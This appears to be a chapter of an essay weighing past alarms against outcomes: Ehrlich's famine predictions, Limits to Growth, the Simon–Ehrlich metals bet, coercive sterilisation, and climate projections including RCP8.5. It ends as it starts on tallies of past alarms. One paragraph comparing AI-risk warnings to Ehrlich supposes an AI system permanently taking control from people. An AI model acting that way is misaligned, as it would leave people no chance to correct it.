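Famines occurred after 1968 in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but on a far smaller scale than predicted. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts deaths in famines that killed more than 100,000 people at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The average fell from about 1.3 million deaths a year to under 0.2 million, while the world population more than doubled.

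These figures are rough. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) warns that the methods for estimating African famine deaths from the 1970s through the 1990s were often no better than those of a century before. But even if the true toll was ten times the estimate, 90 million deaths in half a century would be far fewer than the hundreds of millions predicted for a single decade.

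*The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) counts deaths from hunger differently and puts them at 200 to 300 million since 1968. That figure covers forty years and includes people who died of disease because long-term undernourishment had weakened them, mostly outside famines. Many people died this way before 1968 too. The forecast about the death rate in *The Population Bomb* can be checked without deciding which deaths hunger caused, because the rate covers deaths from every cause. The rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people a year around 1970 to about 10 in the late 1980s.

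Food per person rose by roughly a quarter over the following decades. By 1980, India had some 160 million more people and was importing hardly any grain. But UN News (2026) reports that about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, still went hungry in 2025, including 309 million in Africa. Famine deaths have also risen recently, and the World Peace Foundation's total for the last five years is as high as its total for all of 1990 to 2000.

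Birth rates fell faster than almost anyone expected. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1968, the year *The Population Bomb* came out. Professional demographers also underestimated the decline. *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024) gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% in the estimate a decade earlier. The UN expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*). Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

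### How the forecast went wrong

Ehrlich, like Thomas Malthus in 1798, argued that the need for food grows exponentially while the supply hardly grows. If population grows at 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.02), and so does the amount of food people need. If farmers grow 10% more food than people need today and the harvest stays the same size, need overtakes it in a little under five years (ln 1.1 ÷ 0.02). Even a harvest twice as large as today's need would be enough for only 35 years.

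The conclusion changes if the harvest grows too, because food per person then changes at the growth rate of the harvest minus that of the population. Between 1961 and 2000, the world's average cereal yield rose from about 1.35 to 3.06 tonnes per hectare, or 2.1% a year, while population grew at about 1.8% a year. Yields therefore outpaced population by only 0.3 percentage points a year. If yields had grown at 1.5% a year, food per person from the same fields would have fallen.

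Falling fertility explains very little of why the forecast failed in the 1970s, though people often blame it. There were about 3.55 billion people in 1968. Constant growth of 2% a year would have made that 4.5 billion by 1980, and the actual number was 4.4 billion. Ehrlich expected nearly the right number of people but underestimated how much food they would have. Falling fertility made a big difference only later. At a constant 2%, there would be over 11 billion people today instead of 8.3 billion.

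Most of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the spread of new varieties of wheat and rice along with fertiliser and irrigation. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, sturdy wheats that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had written that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, but he removed that sentence from the 1971 edition.

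Ehrlich's error looks like what Clarke called a failure of nerve, since the seed was already in Indian fields when the book appeared. He underrated what plant breeders could do, much as Newcomb and Bickerton had underrated engineers, but his mistake led him to the opposite kind of conclusion, a prediction of disaster.

He also had the wrong idea of what causes famine. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes how food prices soared in Bangladesh in 1974 without a significant drop in food per person. Floods had made people expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then made food too expensive for poor families. Government policy caused the worst famine of the century, which killed about 30 million people in China from 1959 to 1961. Most famines in recent times have come from war or from rulers who kept food from people. So a famine forecast based only on food per person would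 have been unreliable even with the right harvest figures.

The Ehrlichs and their supporters have argued that the warnings prompted the action that prevented disaster, which would make this a heeded warning. This is partly true of the broader alarm about food. The Rockefeller Foundation had been paying for crop research in Mexico since the 1940s, and worry about hungry, growing populations helped sustain funding for such work. Without the new wheats, many more people might well have starved. But Ehrlich's book came too late to have contributed to them, and he wrote in it that no crash programme could work, so if one did, the book's central claim was false.

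### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from *The Population Bomb*, though lists of failed prophecies often include both. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. They built a computer model called World3 that simulated population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Its equations described how each quantity affected the others, often after a delay.

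In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, growth ended like this:

1. Factories turn out goods, including the machinery for more factories, so industry grows exponentially.
2. Industry uses up a fixed stock of resources, which in 1970 would have lasted 250 years at that year's rate of use.
3. As the best deposits run out, mining and drilling take a larger share of the machinery.
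4. Too little is left to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output falls.
5. Farms and hospitals that depend on industry decline too, and the death rate rises.

In this run, industrial output per person peaks early in the 21st century and population a few decades later. The researchers then changed the assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution caused the collapse instead. In a "stabilised" run, people limited births and investment from 1975 onwards and there was no collapse. All of these runs were scenarios, which show what would follow from given assumptions. The book's overall conclusion was also conditional: if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, that is, by 2072.

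The book also has a table showing how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. Critics have often quoted it as a forecast that oil would run out by 1992, but it was meant to show how quickly exponential growth uses up even a large stock. If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at rate r, they last ln(1 + rs) ÷ r years. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. Five times as much oil would last only 50 years. However, the calculation had the same weakness as Ehrlich's reasoning, because known reserves aren't fixed. The world has since burned more than twice the oil in the 1972 figure, and companies have found more than enough to replace it.

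Researchers at the University of Sussex made a similar objection to World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). When they let technology keep improving by a percent or two a year, in finding resources and controlling pollution for instance, the model no longer collapsed. The MIT team had included better technology in some runs, but mostly as a one-time improvement rather than a continuing one. The two teams therefore disagreed about an assumption, which running the model could not settle.

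Later comparisons with data have supported the model more than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run well and the stabilised run badly. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from an updated World3. The data came closest to the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model's parameters in 2023 and still got a collapse, slightly later than in the original.

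Herrington's scenarios all show much the same growth up to about 2020, so the decades of good fit in these studies mainly confirm that the model reproduces growth. They are not evidence that collapse is coming. It is too early to count *The Limits to Growth* as either a false alarm or a correct one, and people who list it as a failure are judging it by a forecast it did not make.

### The wager over five metals

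In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Simon thought that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find new deposits, use less or switch to something else. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose an imaginary $1,000 basket of metals, with $200 each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet ran from 29 September 1980 to 29 September 1990. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by then, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the price had fallen.

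The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, and all five prices fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, as Bauch recounts in *The Bomb That Never Went Off*. Ehrlich soon argued in print that the bet had measured the wrong thing.

Simon was also lucky with the dates. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than half of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Ehrlich would have won on four of the five metals. These results mean that the price of metal over one decade depends heavily on booms, recessions and wars. They don't mean that metals have become steadily scarcer, since a few steep falls in price can cancel out many small rises.

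The wager is therefore weak evidence about scarcity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that metal prices fall in 40% of decades if Ehrlich's view is right and in 60% if it is wrong. Someone who gave Ehrlich's view a 50% chance before the wager should lower that only to 40% after Simon's win. The famine forecast is a far better test, because a death toll as low as the real one would have been almost impossible if Ehrlich had been right about food.

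Ehrlich also had a point that metal prices are a poor measure of the state of soil, forests or the atmosphere. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon refused, saying that he would bet on human welfare but not on the conditions that might affect it. Carbon dioxide and life expectancy have both risen since then, so each man could have won a bet on the things he cared about.

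### Sterilisation, food aid and the tribute to Ehrlich

Near the end of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong and concluded that his proposals would benefit humanity anyway. But those proposals included the compulsory sterilisation of Indian men with three or more children, for which he wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments. He also praised the Paddocks' plan for "triage", under which the United States would stop sending food to countries it considered hopeless, including India. If the United States had adopted that plan, it would have let people starve in a country that was about to feed itself.

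The United States did not adopt triage, but the Indian government sterilised people by force during the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. It carried out more than 8 million sterilisations in 1976 and 1977. Officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation, and an official inquiry later counted over 1,700 deaths. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980, and doctors there sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across Club of Rome-style population models on a visit to Europe in 1978.

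It is harder to say how much of this was due to Ehrlich. India had started its family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before his book. *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* describes how governments, foundations, the World Bank and the United Nations put large sums into family planning after the Second World War, on the grounds that poor countries needed lower fertility to grow richer. Many of those programmes offered contraception to women who wanted it. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says only that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth "influenced oppressive policies", which seems about right. Birth rates could also fall without coercion. Brazil never had a national programme to limit births, yet its fertility fell from about six children per woman to below two.

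Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93. On 18 November, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a "visionary". *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (Bolt, 2026) drew attention to it on the conservative site Townhall on 1 December. Two days later, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas published an attack in *The Argument*, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026). By her account, the tribute dwells on his butterfly research, gives *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and puts "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She argues that a journal that praises a man's vision has to explain what the vision was, including the sterilisations.

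Demsas is right that the famine predictions plainly failed. Her headline goes too far, though, since Ehrlich got the population of 1980 nearly right and his work on how butterflies and plants evolve together is still well regarded. She also says that the policies he advocated "did" come to pass, which is true of forced sterilisation but does not show that his advocacy caused it. She does give him credit for being so specific, when many people who raise alarms never say anything clear enough to be proved wrong.

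His defenders mostly argue that the disaster is late. Population Connection (2026), the campaign group he co-founded, printed his own version of this argument, that humanity had never solved the problem and had only put it on "a credit card issued by the atmosphere". Modern farming does rely on fossil fuels, especially for fertiliser. But in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* (Prickly Paradigm Press), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes points out that burning fossil fuels, not population growth, is the main driver of climate change. A person in a rich country burns many times more than one in the poor countries where populations grow fastest.

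Ehrlich's own comments on the book were mixed. He told a Stanford audience that he would now give some things in it "different emphasis" (Stanford Woods Institute, *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*), but in 2015 he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote it again. The NESS (2018), a sceptics' society, sensibly argues that his earlier mistakes don't make his later warnings wrong, but are a reason to check whether he still relies on the same false premises.

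### Lessons for other alarms, and where food differs

Any alarm about exponential growth can be checked by asking what it assumes will stay constant. In 1968, Ehrlich assumed that crop yields would, and a skeptic could have tested that assumption against each year's data. Disputing his population figures would have been futile.

The forecasters' certainty also caused much of the damage. Crop research and voluntary contraception were worth funding even if the chance of mass famine was only 10%, and would have been useful even if there was none. Cutting off food aid to India could look defensible only to someone who was sure India was doomed. When people who raise an alarm propose drastic measures, it is worth asking how those measures would look if the alarm turned out to be false.

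Other features of the case are specific to food and births. A poor harvest raises the price of grain, which gives farmers a reason to plant more, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. So millions of people had their own reasons to do what prevented the famine, whether or not they had heard of Ehrlich. Shortages also start in particular places, and governments can send food and learn from a bad year before the next one. Writers who liken Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, to Ehrlich would need to show that something comparable holds back the danger from AI. A company that builds a more capable system earns money from it at once, but it doesn't automatically earn more by making the system safer. And if an AI system permanently took control from people, they would have no later chance to do better.

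## Case history: global warming

Lists of failed prophecies often include global warming alongside overpopulation. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, for example, used a collection of past alarms to predict that global warming would turn out to be another false alarm. But the warming happened, unlike the famines Ehrlich predicted. 2024 was the hottest year on record, about 1.5°C above the late nineteenth-century average.

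Claims about global warming fall into three groups with different track records. Central projections are about how much the earth's average temperature will rise. Damage forecasts are about how that rise will affect particular things, such as sea ice or coastal cities. Catastrophism is the claim that warming will make civilisation collapse or wipe out humanity, often by a stated date.

### Old projections and later temperatures

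Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published since 1970. These came from eleven papers and the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The team compared each projection with the temperatures recorded after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

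A projection can fail this test because the modeller misunderstood the climate, or because the modeller misjudged how much coal and oil people would burn. To separate the two, the team used radiative forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They worked out how strongly temperature responded to forcing, both in each model and in reality:

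implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the answer is roughly how much the world will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

| Test | Passed | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Response to forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Critics most often attack the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988. His middle scenario, which he called perhaps the most plausible, had about 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because he expected more methane and halocarbons, the gases once common in fridges and spray cans. Since 1.54 ÷ 1.27 is about 1.21, his model's climate responded roughly 21% too strongly, which is within the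 margin of error. Part of the overshoot came from governments heeding a different warning, as they had just agreed to phase out many halocarbons to protect the ozone layer.

A fair objection is that the correction excuses forecasters for getting emissions wrong. The uncorrected figure is the right one for judging the warning the Senate heard in 1988, and by that standard Hansen overstated the warming. But even before the correction, the 17 projections as a group did not tend to overstate it, since nearly as many were too cool as too warm.

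Passing was not very hard, because the margins of error are wide over short periods. Several models from the 1970s also passed partly by luck, because two omissions had opposite effects. They ignored the time that oceans take to heat up, which made the projected warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. One of Hausfather's co-authors, Gavin Schmidt, was from the NASA institute where Hansen had built his model, though the team published its data and code for others to check. Still, the early modellers predicted warming when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, and they got the amount about right.

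### Faster warming

For nearly forty years the world warmed by slightly less than 0.2°C per decade. In March 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf published evidence that the rate had gone up. They estimated how much of each year's temperature was due to volcanoes, changes in the sun and El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that heats the whole planet for a year or so. They subtracted those effects, looked for a change of trend in what was left, and found one with each of three statistical methods. In 2011 the same two scientists had looked for an acceleration and found none.

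Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers Foster and Rahmstorf's methods generally sound but points out that nobody can detect an acceleration in the raw temperatures. The result therefore depends on the subtraction, which is imperfect, and their tests did not include that uncertainty. On average, climate models show warming speeding up over about the same period, from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, but individual runs vary so much that the ranges for the two periods overlap.

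Foster replied under Lenssen's article that nobody he knew still believed in the old rate, and that recent estimates ran from 0.24°C to 0.30°C per decade. Even the lowest would take the world past 2°C of warming around 2050. The acceleration is probably real, though its size and cause are uncertain. Whether or not warming has accelerated, the temperature record does not support the idea that the central projections were overblown.

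One possible cause is cleaner air. Sulphur from ships and power stations forms aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Shipping rules and Chinese policy have cut this pollution sharply.

### The "ice age consensus" of the 1970s

Those same particles caused a scare that critics still use against climate scientists. The critics argue that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming, so their agreement on warming is worth little now.

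Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 relevant to the climate of the following decades or century. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. By 1983 other researchers had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times.

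The count only loosely measures scientific opinion, because most of the papers did not forecast a temperature. Many studied a single influence on climate, and Peterson and colleagues classified papers on carbon dioxide as warming and papers on man-made aerosols as cooling, since scientists knew that both were increasing. More direct evidence of what scientists expected comes from a 1977 survey, in which 24 eminent climatologists tended to anticipate slight warming, and from a 1979 US National Research Council panel, which estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The panel's report did not mention an ice age.

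The scare had some basis. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, and winters in the early 1970s were harsh. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much aerosol in the air might be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics soon found that the two had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. Their projection scored worst at predicting temperature among the 17 that Hausfather's team tested. Schneider corrected the work within a few years and later became a prominent voice on warming.

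Magazines greatly amplified the story. *Newsweek*'s "The Cooling World" (1975), probably the most cited article, named four scientists, none of whom offered a projection. *Science Digest* told readers to brace for another ice age but explained later in the article that nobody then alive would see it.

Later writers also cut their quotations short. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report as evidence that the present warm period was ending and the next glacial age would follow. He left out the report's statements that the glacial age was "some 20,000 years from now" and that people had possibly, or even likely, already altered the climate's path. The claim is still popular enough that Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, had to defend the paper count ten years after it came out.

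Global cooling belongs on a list of past alarms, but it was a small one. A few scientists backed it, notably Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin, and one popular book warned that cooling could kill billions by 2050. This is not evidence that climate scientists as a group were once as confident about cooling as they are now about warming.

### Forecasts of damage

Predicting the harm from warming takes more steps than predicting the warming itself, and each extra step can go wrong. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), an account of research at Carnegie Mellon University, Paul Fischbeck blames "the leap" from predicting a climate event to predicting its consequences. Seas may rise as forecast without causing the expected flood damage, because people can build a wall or move.

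Deaths from weather disasters illustrate his point. The World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, although the planet had warmed and its population had nearly doubled. A forecast based on temperature alone would have predicted an increase. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Before Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the Bangladeshi government moved over two million people to shelters, and fewer than 50 people died in the country.

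Some forecasts of physical change also failed. In 2007 the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski projected that the Arctic Ocean could be nearly free of ice in summer by 2013, and Al Gore publicised a similar forecast in 2009. In September 2013 the Arctic still had about 5 million square kilometres of ice. The IPCC's 2007 report included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no proper scientific basis, and the panel withdrew it in 2010.

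But other forecasts were too mild. In 2007, Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found that Arctic summer ice had been shrinking about three times as fast as the average climate model projected. Someone who remembered only Maslowski's forecast would miss this and conclude that scientists exaggerate the loss of ice.

### RCP8.5

Many forecasts of damage also depended on a guess about how much fuel people would burn. For about fifteen years a common choice was RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions published in 2011. The 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario assumed no climate policy and about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. The IPCC's best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3°C by 2081–2100.

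McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain why this once seemed reasonable. Global emissions had risen 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was expensive. Even then, RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop it, told them it had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". Yet many papers called it "business as usual", as if the world were heading there.

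In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. According to Roger Pielke's *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (2026), Christopher Field and US National Academy of Sciences president Marcia McNutt were still defending the scenario's label in 2021.

The group that designs scenarios for climate modellers stopped including emissions this high in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They also called plausibility "a subjective judgment".

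In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the final versions of the scenarios through a simple climate model. In the new highest scenario, which assumes that governments roll back climate policies, the world warms 3.3°C by 2100. The highest scenarios in the three previous generations reached between 4.6°C and 4.9°C. If governments keep their 2025 policies, the estimate is 2.9°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C.

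Donald Trump, who has called both climate change and fears about AI a hoax, posted in May that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and it does not produce the scenarios behind the projections. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, called this account of a routine update "bad faith BS". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *RCP8.5* that the scenario of that name had propped up the climate "crisis" narrative and misinformed costly regulations.

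Researchers disagree about whether RCP8.5 was a heeded warning or an exaggeration from the start. Andrew King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, took the first view, arguing that scientists could drop it because action was making a difference. Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic of the scenario, replied that climate policy had nothing to do with it, since the scenario was never realistic. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, roughly estimated how far each view is right. Expected warming by 2100 is now about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C lower than the roughly 3.5°C in the average scenario without climate policy. So about 40% of the apparent improvement is probably real progress, and the rest comes from having treated an extreme case as the normal one.

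The 0.7°C is uncertain because nobody knows what emissions would have been without climate policies. Cheap solar power would have reduced emissions anyway, but it is cheap partly because governments paid for research and subsidised early buyers. King and Pielke are each right about part of the gap.

*How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) compares the research that used RCP8.5 to an excellent weather forecast for Mars, given to somebody planning a picnic on Earth. This is a good description of a paper that presents damage under RCP8.5 as the expected future. It is less fair to a study of the effects of 4°C of warming, which the world could still reach by other routes. Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under current policies. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from PBL, the Dutch agency where van Vuuren works, warns that warming in the new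 highest scenario could easily exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate.

Pielke counted more than 2,600 studies using the high-end scenarios in the first months of 2026 alone, in *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* (Pielke, 2026). Readers of these studies need to check whether a projected harm is for 3°C or 4.5°C of warming. But Pielke also says, in *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), that the new scenarios do not make the task of cutting emissions any smaller.

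### Dated apocalypses

Catastrophism has the worst record of the three. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 forecasts of a climate-caused apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 had failed. The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it an average of 21 years away.

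About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. These percentages imply that scientists made more than a fifth of the forecasts, so activists and celebrities are not solely to blame. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty also appeared less often in web searches, so the public mostly saw the overconfident ones.

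The score of 0 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Any forecast of human extinction in the count had to be a failure, because nobody would be around to count one that came true. Many of the forecasts also came from the same few people. Rode names Ehrlich and Prince Charles, now King Charles III, as repeat offenders.

Some of the dates were also deadlines for action rather than dates for the disaster. In 2009 Charles said the world had about 100 months to avoid irretrievable collapse. The world had not collapsed when those months ran out in 2017, but he could have replied that collapse was now unavoidable. That makes his warning almost impossible to refute, which is a different fault from naming a day when the world will end.

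People often turn a deadline for action into a predicted date of catastrophe. The IPCC reported in 2018 that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. A few months later, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She later said she had not meant it literally, but many people had already heard a date for the end of the world that seemed to have the IPCC's support.

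Many climate scientists object to alarmist claims about warming. In 2020 RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, published an essay arguing that alarmism can be a form of denial, just as dismissing the problem is. Part of the difficulty is that people understand "catastrophe" differently. UN officials have described 2.5 to 3°C of warming as "catastrophic", meaning drought, floods and the loss of species and coral reefs, while others take the word to mean the end of civilisation.

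### The Gates memo

Bill Gates published a memo, "Three Tough Truths About Climate", in October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially for people in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that a doomsday outlook made people focus too much on near-term emissions, and that money for health and farming would often do more for the poor. He also wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented was valuable.

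Climate scientists mostly disputed Gates's priorities. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said Gates had them backwards, because nothing threatened developing countries more than climate change. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton thought the choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor was a false one, and expected opponents of climate action to misuse the memo. Field was more sympathetic, and thought there was room to discuss whether people often framed the crisis too pessimistically.

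Oppenheimer was right about the misuse. Within days Trump declared victory over the climate "hoax" and announced that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Gates called this a gigantic misreading. He had rejected catastrophism but accepted the central projections, and Trump treated him as having rejected both.

In these replies, none of Gates's scientific critics argues that humanity is about to die out, so on that point he was attacking a view that few of them seem to hold. But some researchers think that the worst cases get too little study. Davidson and Kemp, in *Climate catastrophe*, argue that imagining them is valuable, and in 2022 Luke Kemp and several colleagues called for more research on warming of 3°C or more, which they classed as extreme climate change. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, answered that the world was on course for 2 to 3°C,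 which would miss the Paris Agreement's targets but was not "the apocalypse".

Both positions are reasonable. A disaster can deserve study at a probability of 2%, as long as nobody then presents it as the forecast.

### Dyson, Lindzen and Galileo

Some eminent scientists reject much more than the predictions of apocalypse. Freeman Dyson, one of the great physicists of the twentieth century, wrote in 2007, aged 83, that "all the fuss about global warming is grossly exaggerated". He accepted that carbon dioxide was rising but distrusted the models, which he thought handled clouds, soil and living things badly. He also suggested that better land management could store the extra carbon in topsoil. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, knew far more about the climate than Dyson did. In 2001 he and two colleagues proposed that as the tropics warm,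 high clouds shrink and let more heat escape into space, like the iris of an eye opening. A strong enough effect would cancel much of the warming.

Clarke's law fails here much as it did with Hinton and LeCun, even though Dyson and Lindzen seem to be just the kind of scientists it describes. Dyson disputed how big the problem was, not whether it was possible. He also said that soil could absorb the carbon, and the law would make him almost certainly right about that. Age doesn't separate the two camps either, since Hansen is only a year younger than Lindzen.

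Dyson's fame is not much help in judging his opinion either. He told an interviewer in 2009 that his main objection was to the intolerance of climate scientists, and that he did not know much about the technical facts. That admission is a better starting point for weighing it than his age is.

Dissenters and their allies also draw historical comparisons. At a Republican debate in 2011, Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, defended his doubts about climate science by saying that Galileo "got outvoted for a spell". Others cite Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists rejected for decades, or the doctors who showed that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. In a 1996 essay, Lindzen compared the alarm over warming to eugenics, which many respectable scientists had once supported.

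Schmidt (2014), in *On arguing by analogy*, objects that such comparisons show only how the speaker already feels about climate science. People who trust it compare its critics to flat-earthers, while those who distrust it compare them to Galileo. He rightly argues that mainstream science has withstood many challenges and occasionally been overturned by one, and that nobody can tell which case is which without examining the data. He adds that because consensuses are rarely overturned, it is sensible to start by assuming that a consensus is probably valid. This is also a base-rate argument, and he gives no count to support it, but his assumption is surely a better starting point than the opposite one.

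Wegener's supporters eventually won because ships found magnetic stripes in the ocean floor, which had formed as it spread. Measurements have given Lindzen less support. Later satellite studies found that the iris effect was weak at best, and in 2021 the IPCC put the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide at about 3°C, while he had argued for 1°C or less. In 2004 the magazine *Reason* reported that he was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in twenty years. The climate modeller James Annan tried to take the bet, but they never agreed on the odds. The year 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than 2004, and El Niño accounts for some but not most of the difference.

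### Right at the centre, exaggerated at the edge

Global warming is the clearest example of an alarm that was right in its main prediction and exaggerated in its most extreme ones. The average temperature rose about as much as the early modellers projected, but every prediction of an apocalypse by a date that has now passed has failed. A list of past alarms could therefore count global warming as a success or a failure, depending on which of these predictions the compiler means by the term. A person in 1990 who noticed Ehrlich's failures and dismissed Hansen as well would have avoided a false belief about the end of the world but been wrong about the next thirty-five years of temperatures.

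The global warming case does not show that every exaggerated alarm is right about the underlying danger. Climate scientists were right because they understood how carbon dioxide traps heat and could check their projections against thermometer readings every year. Svante Arrhenius had used the heat-trapping effect to estimate future warming as early as 1896. People who warn about AI have evidence from incidents and experiments, but no theory of that quality.

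## Counted collections of past alarms

Ehrlich's failed prediction of famines and Hansen's correct prediction of warming can't show which outcome is more common. That requires collecting past alarms and counting the outcomes. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green of the University of South Australia and Scott Armstrong of the University of Pennsylvania collected 26 alarms and judged that none had been accurate. Two researchers writing for the European Environment Agency examined 88 alarms that critics had called false, and agreed with the critics about only four. Several alarms are on both lists.

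### The 26 alarms

Green and Armstrong used structured analogies, a forecasting method that is meant to stop people from picking the one comparison that suits them. They had earlier tried it on conflicts, such as an international crisis over water, and found it much more accurate than asking experts what they expected. For global warming, they went through four steps:

1. They searched the literature and asked experts for past cases of widespread alarm over a serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. This produced 71 proposals.
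2. They kept an alarm if it predicted a human catastrophe from the effects of human activity on the physical environment, if experts, politicians and the media endorsed it, and if it came with calls for strong action. They also had to know the outcome. This left 26.
3. They coded each alarm. The accuracy of the forecast got −1 if the effect went in the wrong direction, 0 if there was little or no effect, and +1 if the forecast was accurate. They also coded whether governments had intervened and whether that had helped.
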